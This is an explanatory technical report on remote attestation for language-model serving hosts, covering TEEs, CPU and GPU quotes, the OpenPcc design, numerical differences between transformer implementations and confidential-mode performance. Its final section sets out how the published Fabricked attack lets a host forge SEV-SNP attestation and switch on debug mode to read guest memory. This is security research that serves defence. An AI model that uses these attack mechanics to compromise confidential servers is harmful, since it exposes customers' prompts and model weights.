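# Remote attestation of model-serving hosts and the separate verification of each transformer implementation

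## What remote attestation reports and what counts as a transformer implementation

In remote attestation, a machine sends signed evidence of its hardware and loaded software to a distant party, which checks the evidence before trusting the machine. This is useful to customers of a language-model service, who send their prompts to computers they neither own nor can inspect. A customer may want to know that nobody has tampered with the computer and that it runs the advertised model, which are separate questions. Current language models are transformers, neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. Many different programs can run the same weights, so checking one program gives a customer little assurance about another.

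The host is the physical server together with its firmware, its operator and its hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines). It is compromised if an attacker controls its firmware, hypervisor, operating system or hardware. The attacker then also controls what the host reports when a customer asks which software it has loaded. An inspection program installed on the host does not solve this, because the operating system controls the data that program receives when it reads a file. Each software check depends on a lower layer that could give it false data. This chain of dependence ends only at a component that the attacker cannot alter, holding a signing key that the attacker cannot read. Engineers call this component a root of trust. On a server, it is usually part of the processor or a separate security chip, with key material that the manufacturer put there.

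### Roles, measurements and the quote

The standard vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It is part of the work on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The RFC calls the machine under examination the attester and the machine's set of claims about itself the evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the measurements it expects from approved components. The verifier then gives a result to the relying party, which decides whether to send the prompt, release a decryption key, or refuse. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign. The root of trust produces no evidence of its own soundness, so the verifier has to rely on the endorser for that assurance, and attestation therefore moves trust from the operator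 to the chip maker.

In a language-model service, the server is the attester and the customer's own software is the relying party. The customer, a third party or the operator can run the verifier, but if the operator runs it, the customer must again take the operator's word. Reference values raise the same problem, because a hash that the operator publishes for its own private build shows only that the server loaded what the operator built. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026), a paper by the vendor Confidential.ai, addresses this by making the machine image reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild it from public source and compare the hash. The paper adds that attestation establishes where software came from and how it was built, but not whether the source code is safe.

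A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a component, a short value that changes if even one bit of the component changes. In measured boot, each layer of software measures the next one before starting it. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of code in read-only memory that hashes the bootloader, which then hashes the operating system. A malicious bootloader could record a false hash for the operating system, but it could not erase its own hash, which the read-only code had already recorded.

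That last property depends on how the hardware stores the hashes. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers, keeps them in registers that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend a register, an operation that IETF's *YANG-CHARRA for TPMs* (2022) describes as a "folding hash function". If R is the register's present value, m the new measurement and H the hash function, then

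R_new = H(R_old ‖ m),

where ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. A toy version shows the effect. Let the register start at 0, and replace H with the remainder of 10R + m after division by 97. Firmware, bootloader and operating system have the measurements 12, 45 and 7. The register goes to 12, then 68, then 8, and the verifier's reference value is 8. If an attacker swaps in a bootloader whose measurement is 46, the register ends at 18. If the firmware and the bootloader load in the wrong order, it ends at 68. Software running later can keep extending the register, but to hide the swap it must find an input that brings the value back to 8. In the toy that takes a moment's arithmetic. With a real hash function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a feasible way to do it.

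On cloud servers the attester is often a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a whole virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a hardware-isolated area of a processor meant to protect code and data from the rest of the host. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the CVM's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. According to Arko and Asad, the processor's security unit combines the firmware, operating system, initial filesystem and user programs into one cumulative launch measurement before the guest system starts. Anything loaded later is recorded only if software that has already been measured hashes it and reports the hash. This includes the model's weights, unless the image contains them.

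The hardware reports its measurements by signing them, and the signed set is called a quote. An attacker could save a quote before taking over the machine and replay it afterwards. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and the hardware includes it in what it signs. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for checking the bills of language-model services. Its verifier requires a quote, made in response to a fresh challenge, that ties together the approved program's measurement, a digest of the registered deployment and a public key. The program keeps the matching private key inside the protected boundary and signs its later records with it, so the verifier does not need a new quote for each answer.

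A nonce shows that a signature is recent, but not when the measurements it covers were taken. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may generate the values long before it signs them, and that its state may change immediately afterwards. For example, a server that booted three weeks ago can return a fresh signature today over three-week-old hashes.

Evidence also differs between platforms. A server with graphics processors (GPUs) is a composite device in the RATS architecture, and an attested language-model service such as OpenPcc has to combine evidence from the CPU and the GPU. Even for CPUs alone, the verifier needs separate code for each format. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note in *TrustMee* that Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats TDX and SEV-SNP on bare metal and on Microsoft's Azure cloud as four distinct platforms. Existing verifiers load this code as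 native plugins that parse data an attacker may have written, and a flaw in one plugin can compromise the checks made by all the others. TrustMee runs each piece of checking code in a sandbox and adds the code's hash to the result, so that the relying party can see which code produced it.

### Four claims and three attackers

Someone who calls a host "uncompromised" on the strength of a quote may mean any of four things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal:

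1. The hardware claim: a genuine processor of the stated make produced the evidence.
2. The load claim: the machine loaded the approved software.
3. The runtime claim: the approved software, unaltered, is still what runs.
4. The computation claim: the software that runs computes the intended model.

A valid quote with matching measurements is direct evidence for the hardware claim and the load claim. The load claim depends on the hardware claim, because anyone who can sign with a stolen attestation key can sign any measurement. The runtime claim also requires that the processor's isolation has kept everyone out since boot, and the security company Eclypsium has demonstrated memory tampering in that interval between check and use.

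A quote provides very little evidence for the computation claim, because a hash identifies a program without showing whether the program is correct. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from being chosen, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. Nobody had broken into the servers, and every server would have passed if customers had attested it against the hash of the faulty release.

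How far attestation can be trusted depends on what the attacker controls. TEE designers mostly assume an attacker who controls the host's software, including the hypervisor, operating system and network. Arko and Asad include cloud administrators, other tenants and data-centre staff in this group as long as they act through software. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues also assume that the cloud provider controls the host's operating system and hypervisor, but they assume that it cannot make the attestation mechanism sign false statements. The second assumption is reasonable for their purpose of protecting the verifier, but a customer needs to know whether it is true.

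An attacker with physical access can do more. Arko and Asad list probing the memory bus, inserting devices between processor and memory, inducing hardware faults and opening the chip itself. They acknowledge that such attacks can break a TEE's guarantees, and they place them out of scope. This exclusion is common and defensible in engineering, but it is a poor fit for language-model services, because the customer often wants protection most from the operator, and the operator (or the data centre it rents from) has physical access to the machine. Birkholz and colleagues similarly observe that one may reasonably trust a device on one's own premises and distrust the same device on someone else's.

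The remaining attacker has broken into the protected guest, for example through a flaw in the program that handles customers' requests. Memory encryption does not stop this attacker, whose code now runs inside the guest that the encryption protects. The launch measurement also stays the same, because it records what the machine loaded at startup, which was the approved software containing the flaw.

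### SAGE: attestation by timing

Hardware roots of trust came late to GPUs, where almost all of a model's computation happens. Earlier work tried to do without them by timing the GPU's response to a challenge. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) does this for the A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a small program and an unpredictable challenge. The program computes a checksum over its own code, seeded by the challenge, reading that code in a pseudo-random order. It occupies every multiprocessor and as many registers as possible, so that an attacker who inserts even a few instructions must either get the checksum wrong or return it late. If the right checksum arrives in time, the verifier concludes that the genuine program is running. The two sides then agree on a secret key, and after that the GPU accepts only commands that carry proof of the key.

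The design's main advantage is that it needs no secret in the GPU, since attackers have extracted such secrets before. But it makes strong assumptions. It still depends on a hardware root of trust, because the verifier runs in an Intel SGX enclave, a TEE on the same machine's CPU. The verifier must also know the exact GPU model, core count, memory layout and clock speed, because an operator who secretly installed a faster card would gain time to forge the checksum. Ivanov and colleagues consider this practical where the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware. Their 2023 threat model covers only remote attackers who can change software but not hardware, so it doesn't address customers who don't trust the operator.

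Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in a preprint also titled *SAGE*, timed a checksum loop repeated 100,000 times. It took 0.4941 seconds on average, and they set the alarm 2.5 standard deviations above that, at 0.4964 seconds. With one do-nothing instruction added to the loop, the minimum running time was 0.4966 seconds, so the tampering was detectable by a margin of 0.2 milliseconds. But this result is for a version without self-modifying code, which the design uses to defend against an attacker who runs an altered copy of the program while computing the checksum over the original. Adding that defence cut the GPU's utilisation to 75% of its peak, and they concede that the larger loop it requires narrows the time difference on which detection depends. They could restore full utilisation by putting another loop inside the first, but the CPU-side check would then take 497 seconds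 on one machine and 2,337 on another, which they judged impractical.

The program is also useless on any other kind of GPU until someone rewrites it and times it again. The model's own computation likewise depends on particular hardware and code.

### From a request to a token

A customer's request reaches the server as a list of messages. The serving stack, meaning all the software between a request and its answer, first uses a chat template to turn the list into a single text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang schedules the request and usually processes it in a batch with other customers' requests.

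Du and colleagues write the next stage as a function. It takes the input tokens, the current state of the KV cache and some private randomness, and returns the output tokens, a code for why generation stopped, a trace of the execution and a new cache state. The KV cache stores the attention keys and values computed for earlier tokens. If the beginning of a new request matches a stored entry, the engine reuses that entry and computes only the rest. Small GPU programs called kernels carry out the operations, and each pass ends with one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A sampler uses these scores to pick a token, following settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The engine then appends the token and repeats the process.

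Any of these stages can change the answer even if the weights are unchanged. With the wrong chat template, the model receives different text from what its developers trained it to expect. A faulty cache can supply results from another prefix. The Anthropic bug that Karvonen and colleagues recall was in the stage that selects tokens.

Suppose, then, that two servers agree on the template, the tokenizer, the weights and the sampler settings, and that neither has a bug. Their outputs can still differ, because addition on a computer depends on the order of the terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic,

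(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

The format keeps 24 binary digits of precision, and near 100 million the numbers it can represent lie 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. A transformer adds up thousands of products at a time in each layer, and a GPU splits each sum into parts that it computes in parallel. How it groups them depends on the kernel and the batch size, and so can depend on how many other customers are using the server. Spreading the model over several GPUs changes the grouping again. Karvonen and colleagues also list the GPU's architecture and the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, as causes of numerical differences. They add that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, the other requests in the batch can affect which sub-networks a token passes through.

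The discrepancies are tiny and usually harmless. They matter when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, because a difference in a late decimal place can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on the changed text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one engine ran the same prompt 1,000 times on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The engine produced 80 different outputs even though it always took the highest-scoring token, so sampling introduced no randomness. Different engines also produce measurably different numerical results from identical weights.

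Kernels can use the same order of operations for every batch size. Karvonen and colleagues report that such kernels give identical results as long as the model, inference implementation and device stay the same. A verifier that matches the host on all three can rerun a request and require identical results. If the engine or GPU differs, the verifier has to accept some deviation and decide how much.

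### Implementations and verification coverage

It is reasonable to define a transformer implementation as a specific combination of model code, engine, kernels, number format, parallel layout and accelerator that computes a given model. Where to draw the boundary is partly a choice. Karvonen and colleagues have a provider follow a specification that fixes the architecture and weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed, but the verifier may treat several GPU types or parallel layouts as equally acceptable. Grouping them this way requires evidence, so the stricter count keeps the implementations separate until someone has compared them.

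Verification coverage is the set of implementations and properties for which someone has actually carried out a check. It is easiest to picture as a table, with implementations as rows and properties as columns. An invented extract might look like this, for a single model:

| Implementation | Approved build loaded | Outputs agree with a reference run | Sampler follows the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
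| Engine A, attention backend 1, GPU type 1, 16-bit | checked | checked | checked |
| Engine A, attention backend 1, GPU type 1, 8-bit | checked | unchecked | unchecked |
| Engine A, attention backend 1, GPU type 2, 16-bit | checked | unchecked | unchecked |
| Engine B, attention backend 2, GPU type 1, 16-bit | checked | unchecked | unchecked |

The table grows quickly. An operator with 3 engines, 2 attention backends (alternative sets of kernels for the attention operation), 2 GPU types, 2 number formats and 4 models has 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 96 combinations, or 288 cells across the three properties above. Some combinations will not exist, since not every engine supports every backend. But the count also leaves out parallel layouts, and running each model on 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs would raise the 96 combinations to 384. All of an engine's rows also need rechecking after each new release of that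 engine.

Attestation fills the first column easily, because computing a hash takes no understanding of the program. The other columns require running the implementation and comparing results, or proving something about its code. A result for one row can sometimes carry over to another, but only if there is a reason to expect it to. If two rows share the same sampler code, a test of how it handles the temperature setting may well hold for both. Agreement with a reference run is harder to transfer, because changing the GPU or the kernels changes the arithmetic that was tested.

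## OpenPcc: an attested language-model service step by step

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an attested language-model service built entirely from hardware that anyone can buy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the deployed service that it most resembles, runs on Apple's own chips, so Apple both operates the service and vouches for it. OpenPcc's designers wanted Intel and NVIDIA to vouch for the hardware while another company ran the service. Their open-source prototype runs Llama-3 8B, a small open model, under the vLLM engine in a TDX virtual machine, called the inference node, with one NVIDIA H100 GPU attached. A gateway routes traffic to the node, and a client program on the customer's computer checks the node's evidence before sending a prompt.

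OpenPcc is designed to keep prompts and answers confidential from a cloud provider or service administrator who has privileged access to all the infrastructure and wants to read or log them. Its threat model excludes side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like), denial of service, and attacks made through the prompt, such as jailbreaks. The design includes no test of whether the model computes its answers correctly.

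### From boot to two signed reports

As the node boots, TDX records measurements in several registers. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, lists the ones a verifier needs. MRTD covers the guest's initial memory, typically its virtual firmware. Four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, work like those of a TPM and record what loads during and after boot. A changed kernel or inference engine can therefore alter only the RTMRs and leave MRTD unchanged. A further value, MRSEAM, identifies the Intel module that enforces TDX's isolation.

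The node then generates a key pair for elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, a method that lets two parties compute the same secret after exchanging only public keys. The private key stays in the CVM's encrypted memory. The public key is still unsigned, so the client has no reason to believe it belongs to a protected machine.

When a request for attestation arrives, the guest obtains a report of its measurement registers from the processor. The report includes a 64-byte field for the guest's own data. Other machines can't verify this report directly, so the guest passes it to Intel's quoting enclave, a small protected program that runs outside the guest. The enclave derives an attestation key from a secret in the processor's fuses and signs the report with it to produce a quote. A chain of certificates ending at Intel's root certifies the key. Anyone who checks the chain learns that a genuine Intel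 platform reported those measurements, unless someone has found a way to forge quotes.

The GPU signs its own report. NVIDIA has published few details of the process, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from intercepted exchanges between NVIDIA's software and an H100. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each chip. The GPU derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. It certifies the attestation key with the identity key, then signs the report with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records and the driver and firmware versions.

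The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's attestation key to NVIDIA's root. It uses its own stored copy of the root because the driver, which supplies part of the chain, could be compromised. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then verifies the report's signature, downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of permitted measurements for that driver and firmware, called reference integrity manifests, and compares the report's measurements with them. If any measurement does not match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. NVIDIA also hosts this check as the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. A client that accepts the result knows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA released. A match gives no independent assurance that the firmware is sound, because NVIDIA supplies both the firmware and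 the reference values, and most of the code is closed.

In OpenPcc, Intel's software on the node gathers the CPU and GPU evidence and sends both to Intel Trust Authority, a verifier that Intel hosts. Trust Authority returns one token covering both processors, signed with its own key. The node supplies its public key K when it asks for the token, which then carries the hash

h = SHA-512(n ‖ K),

where n is a nonce from Trust Authority. If the gateway passes a different public key to the client, the hash no longer matches.

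The roles are only partly separate. Intel makes the processor, certifies its attestation key and, in this prototype, also runs the verifier for the whole machine. A customer who stops trusting the operator therefore has to trust Intel in all three roles. CENSUS adds that Intel can derive the private key that certifies attestation keys, so it could re-sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain, though CENSUS considers this unlikely.

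### What the client checks

The client first verifies the token's signature with Intel's published keys, which it downloads from an address in the token's header. Any client that does this must confirm that the address belongs to Intel, because a forger could otherwise sign a token with their own key and link to that key in the header.

The client then checks the token against its policy. The token must be within its validity period, and the guest must not be in debug mode. The GPU must be the expected model, with secure boot on, its debug interface off, and measurements that match NVIDIA's manifests. The client also compares MRTD with the expected firmware digest. Finally, it recomputes h from the nonce and the public key it received. If every check passes, the client knows that Intel's service recently accepted evidence from a TDX guest with an H100, and that the guest presented this public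 key. The client has to judge how recent the evidence is from the dates on the token, which lasts five minutes, because the nonce came from Trust Authority rather than from the client.

The client may learn less about the node's software than *OpenPcc* claims. The paper argues that a provider could not secretly ship an image that logs prompts, because the measurements cover the firmware, kernel and application code. But MRTD is the only CPU measurement it names among the checks on an inference node. If the client compares nothing else, the load claim holds only for the firmware, and a provider could replace the kernel or vLLM and still pass the checks.

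The policy also accepts a platform that Intel reports as "OutOfDate", meaning that its firmware or microcode lacks current fixes. Gu and colleagues cite a long series of published flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP that require timely updates, so a host with a known flaw could satisfy this client. A stricter policy would reduce availability somewhat whenever Intel issued a fix, but a customer who distrusts the operator should probably accept that, since the operator decides when to install the updates.

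In OpenPcc's design, the provider publishes its software and measurements in a transparency log, which gives the client its reference values. The log would list every measurement the provider has ever advertised, and an independent operator would sign it. The client would reject any measurement missing from the log, even if the quote was valid. The provider could still ship a malicious build, but doing so would leave a public trace that auditors could investigate.

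The prototype has no such log and boots from an ordinary Debian image. Its designers list the log as future work, along with a reproducible image and a relay that would hide the customer's internet address. Their comparison table nevertheless marks OpenPcc as having reproducible builds and user anonymity, so it describes the intended system, not the one they tested.

### The encrypted request and the answer

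The client combines its own private key with the node's public key to derive a 256-bit session key. It encrypts the prompt with AES-256-GCM, a cipher that also detects tampering, and sends the encrypted prompt along with its own public key. The gateway can see which node should receive the request but cannot read the prompt. The node derives the same session key, decrypts the prompt inside the CVM and passes it to vLLM. Separate keys, which the driver and the GPU established at startup, protect data crossing the link between the CPU and GPU.

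The node encrypts the answer under the session key, and nobody signs it. The client can accept it as the node's because only the holder of the node's private key could have derived the same session key. The client therefore knows where the answer came from, but not which weights or kernels produced it. A provider could bind a digest of the weights into the evidence, but OpenPcc's client does not check for one.

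Before sending the answer, the node wipes the decrypted prompt and the KV-cache entries made for it. The client cannot observe the wipe and has to rely on the software's identity, so a policy that checks only the firmware gives the client little reason to believe the wipe happens.

### What the design stops if the hardware holds

If a client did compare every register with an audited build, the designers would have a strong case that prompts stay private. On an ordinary server, an administrator who controls the hypervisor can copy a virtual machine's memory and read every prompt in it. With TDX, the copy contains only ciphertext. The administrator can't log in to the guest either, because the intended image has no shell, remote login or privileged account. Swapping the kernel changes a measurement, and debug mode shows up in the token. In confidential mode, the GPU rejects attempts to read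 its memory from outside.

Diverting the traffic doesn't help an attacker, since a node without the private key cannot decrypt the request. Tokens expire within minutes, so an old one soon stops working. The designers also consider a service provider and a cloud operator who collude and own everything except the chips. The two would still need Intel's token-signing key, or a valid CPU quote containing their own public key. This is a large improvement on an ordinary service, where a single dishonest administrator can expose requests. The protection assumes that attackers cannot obtain usable evidence from a genuine machine elsewhere and relay it.

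Gu and colleagues examined how data moves between the protected CPU guest and an H100. The channel that carries the driver's commands to the GPU encrypted their contents but left most of the metadata in plaintext. A hostile host could see which phase a command was in, and might also be able to reorder, repeat or omit commands by altering the pointers that mark positions in the queue. The duration of large memory transfers revealed their size. The researchers could not assess the path that CUDA programs use, because the software is closed-source. They did not recover any prompts, and they reported the problems to NVIDIA. But if a host can reorder commands, it has some influence over execution that an attestation report would not show.

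### Attesting CPU and GPU together on Google Cloud

CENSUS tried to attest both the Intel CPU and the H100 GPU on early-access Google Cloud machines. Intel's combined method, which OpenPcc uses, failed because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS manually chained two checks. The client sent a nonce, and a server program in the guest created a certificate and put the nonce and the certificate's hash into the CPU quote. The client checked the quote against Intel's root certificate and known measurements. It then opened an encrypted connection using the same certificate, requested the GPU's evidence, and validated that evidence through NVIDIA's service.

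The server program chooses the nonce for the GPU, so the client has to trust that program to query the right GPU and report the result accurately. This trust is reasonable only because the CPU quote has already identified the program. Any weakness in the CPU check therefore also weakens the GPU check.

CENSUS found that the GPU's report includes hashes of the firmware that the driver loads, but gives no assurance about the driver itself. The driver sets up the encrypted session between the CPU and GPU, so a malicious driver could undermine that session while the GPU still passed attestation. The verifier therefore has to establish the driver's integrity from the CPU side, for instance through a root filesystem whose contents the guest verifies. Checking only MRTD is not enough, because this firmware measurement does not cover a driver on the guest's disk.

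Finding reference values was also difficult. The team could match RTMR1 exactly using a standard Ubuntu image, and Google's tool reproduced MRTD. But Google had not published the firmware's source code, so the team could confirm the firmware's identity but not read its code. Nobody outside Intel had an official way to rebuild the TDX module, so the team had to take the MRSEAM value on trust. These results date from April 2025 and concern a preview service, and Intel or Google may have fixed the combined method since. Fixing compatibility would not close the gap around the driver, because that gap comes from what the GPU measures.

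### The verifier's own code

CENSUS also found a bug in Intel Trust Authority during its tests and reported it to Intel. The firm advises clients to compare the token's contents with the original quote, because a client that accepts the token alone relies on Intel's web service as its root of trust. Checking the quote directly avoids this, but the client's own verification code then has to be correct.

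That code must parse the evidence, validate the signatures and certificates, confirm that the report contains the expected nonce or key, and compare the measurements with a policy. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, whose TrustMee verifier runs each platform's checking code in a sandbox, point out that the verifier must not let that code's output decide which policy applies. Otherwise, malicious code could label its output as TDX evidence and the verifier would apply the TDX policy to it. TrustMee identifies the code by its hash or signer before looking at its output. Signatures on the code need an expiry date or a means of revocation, since an attacker could otherwise bring back an old version with a known flaw.

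Some container platforms bind into the quote a policy listing the container images the host may start and the commands it may run inside the guest. Trustee passes on only a digest of this policy, so a correct comparison can still leave the relying party not knowing what the policy permits. TrustMee includes a component that reads the policy and reports the permitted images, commands and debug settings, which lets the relying party see whether the host can access the guest. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues acknowledge that no sandbox can detect vendor-approved checking code that misinterprets the evidence.

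### Key release and three other designs

OpenPcc serves a public model, so it has no weights to hide from the host. A company with proprietary weights can store them encrypted and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation. Both the company and the customer are then relying parties.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, describes the exchange. The protected program sends a key-management service a signed attestation document containing a temporary public key. The service verifies the document, uses the public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the model weights, and returns the encrypted key. Only the program that holds the matching private key can recover the weight key and decrypt the model.

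If the key service runs in the model owner's cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. A key service inside the TEE avoids this but is harder to build. The owner must also withdraw access from retired versions of the protected program. Otherwise an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw, pass attestation, receive the key and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend a generic program that can load many different models. This makes maintenance easier, but the program's measurement then does not identify the loaded model.

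NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* applies key release to Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software containers. Each group of containers runs in its own small CVM, and a key broker releases the model's key after checking the CPU and GPU. NVIDIA presents this as protection against the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators. It explicitly excludes attacks on availability, the security of network connections between applications, and vulnerabilities in the application itself. The application includes the inference engine, so the architecture does not defend against an attacker who breaks into the guest through the engine.

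Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents a commercial service that offers both ways of placing the verifier. On Intel machines, Trust Authority issues a token, much as in OpenPcc. On AMD machines, a proxy in the customer's environment sends a fresh nonce and checks the CPU's evidence itself, relying on NVIDIA's service only for the GPU. This removes the chip maker's hosted verifier from the CPU check, but the customer must still trust AMD's keys and the proxy, which Cohere supplies.

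Cohere also has a form of the software log that OpenPcc lacks. It publishes signed policies containing the expected measurements, and on AMD machines the proxy installs a policy only if its signature ties it to the public Rekor transparency log. Cohere also states that its software is open source and reproducible. However, its documentation overstates the result of a fresh challenge by saying it reflects the environment's "current state", since a fresh nonce does not mean the measurements were taken recently.

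### What confidential mode costs

The OpenPcc paper compares three set-ups on the same machine: vLLM alone, vLLM behind an ordinary gateway, and the full system with TDX and the GPU's confidential mode enabled. The second is the fairer baseline, since most commercial services have a gateway anyway. The tests covered 16 combinations of prompt length (32 to 1,024 tokens) and batch size (up to 64 requests). Compared with the second set-up, the full system took a median of 6.73% longer to produce the first token and generated later tokens 3.78% more slowly. The largest increase in time to the first token was 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt. The ordinary gateway could slow the service far more than the protection did. With 64 requests of 1,024 tokens each, it reduced the speed of each stream from 63 to 26 tokens per second.

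These percentages combine the cost of the hardware's protection with that of OpenPcc's own protocol, because both change between the second and third set-ups. Timings of the individual steps separate them better. Obtaining a token from Trust Authority took 2,032 milliseconds, or 3,305 on a cold start. The client's three checks took 1.53 milliseconds in total, and deriving the session key and encrypting the prompt took less than half a millisecond. If N requests share a token, attestation adds roughly

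2,032/N + 1.53 milliseconds

to each. One stream producing 128-token answers at the measured 88 tokens per second completes about 206 requests in five minutes, which brings the cost to around 11 milliseconds per request. Most of the remaining slowdown presumably comes from TDX and the GPU's confidential mode.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) investigated why the hardware's protection reduces performance. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they switched protection on and off on one machine and kept everything else the same. Arithmetic on the GPU was almost unaffected. The main slowdown on a single GPU came from launching kernels, which took 15.7 microseconds each with protection and 3.45 without, because the commands travel over an encrypted channel.

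They then built a synthetic program that imitates generating one token, with about 181 launches. Protection raised its running time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. The extra 12 microseconds measured per isolated launch account for only about 2,200 of the 3,700 added microseconds, so protection delays launches more in a real sequence than in isolation. When the program recorded all the launches in advance as a single unit, called a CUDA graph, protection raised the running time from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds, only 4%. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds further overhead that depends on how much they communicate.

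NVIDIA tested a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters on its B300 GPUs and advertised "up to 98%" of the unprotected speed, although its own table includes larger losses. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) studied an H100 that repeatedly swapped three models in and out of its memory. Every swap sends a whole model through the encrypted link between CPU and GPU.

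| Source | Hardware and workload | Throughput lost to confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, CUDA graphs and patched engine | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | about 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 system, Qwen3.5 397B | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, SGLang as shipped, without CUDA graphs | about 35–39% |
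| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100, swapping three models | about 31–41% |

The last row is converted from the reported finding that throughput was 45–70% higher without protection. For a service that keeps one model loaded and configures its engine well, performance overhead is no longer a serious objection to confidential GPUs.

Confidential mode can change which transformer implementation runs, including which kernels compute the model and the order in which they add numbers. Asad and Grunseid report that it disables multicast, which lets one GPU send data to several others at once. Some kernels depend on multicast, including one that combines partial sums from several GPUs, so the engine has to use another path in their place. Confidential mode also makes the GPU's usual timers unreliable, and engines use those timers to choose the fastest kernel for each operation. A provider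 that tested its model's outputs in ordinary mode would therefore need to test them again in confidential mode, even on the same GPU with the same weights.

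## Fabricked, TEE.fail and DDRop: attestation forged by whoever controls the machine

OpenPcc keeps prompts private only if the processor keeps the host out of the CVM and signs only true measurements. Between October 2025 and September 2026, three research teams published attacks that defeat these requirements on current Intel or AMD server processors. Fabricked requires only control of the host's software. TEE.fail requires a device that listens on the wires between processor and memory, and DDRop requires one that interferes with those wires. Whoever owns and runs the machine already has this kind of access, which an outside criminal would struggle to get.

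### Fabricked: relying on firmware that nobody trusts

In its threat model for SEV-SNP, AMD trusts the hardware, its microcode, the CVM's own image and the firmware of the Platform Security Processor (PSP), an on-chip co-processor that sets up CVMs and signs their attestation reports. AMD explicitly does not trust the UEFI, the motherboard maker's startup firmware, because a cloud provider can replace it. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that SEV-SNP's security nevertheless depended on a setup step that the UEFI performed.

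An AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric. Routing rules in the fabric determine whether a request for a given address goes to main memory or to a device such as a network card. The right rules depend on the motherboard and what is plugged into it, and this information is available to the board maker's UEFI firmware but not to AMD's firmware. AMD therefore has the PSP set and write-protect the rules for main memory, while the UEFI sets the rules for devices. The PSP then checks the memory layout before turning on SEV-SNP.

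This arrangement had two flaws. The device rules stayed writable unless the UEFI requested that the PSP lock them, and the PSP never checked that they were locked. The fabric also applied the device rules first when it routed the PSP's own requests, even if the address belonged to main memory. Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether AMD intended this order or it is a hardware bug. A malicious host could leave the device rules unlocked and use them to divert the PSP's writes.

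The attack depended on misdirecting the PSP's writes that set up the reverse map table, which records the permissions for each 4-kilobyte page of memory. The table is in main memory, and some of its entries protect the table itself. Because the PSP's writes went elsewhere, the table kept whatever the hypervisor had put there beforehand, and setup finished without an error. The hypervisor could then change the table freely and remove the protection that stops the host from overwriting a CVM's memory.

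The researchers used this in two ways. They switched on debug mode for a running CVM, which lets the hypervisor ask the PSP to decrypt the guest's memory. The debug setting is encrypted, so the host cannot simply write a 1 there, but it can replace the encrypted block with another one, which decrypts to effectively random bits. Each attempt therefore has a one-in-two chance of turning the setting on, and the expected number of attempts is

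1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = 2.

Over 1,006 trials, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. OpenPcc's client refuses guests in debug mode, but such a check would not help because the host can wait to attack until the guest has passed attestation.

In the other demonstration, they started a malicious image and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a harmless one. The PSP then signed a report containing the harmless measurement every time. The load claim was false, although the hardware claim was still true because a genuine AMD processor had signed the report with its own key.

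The only equipment the attack needs is a server that accepts modified firmware, and the researchers' changes to Linux came to about 450 lines of code. Some motherboards reject firmware that their maker has not signed, but SEV-SNP does not check for that protection, and cloud providers often have their own boards.

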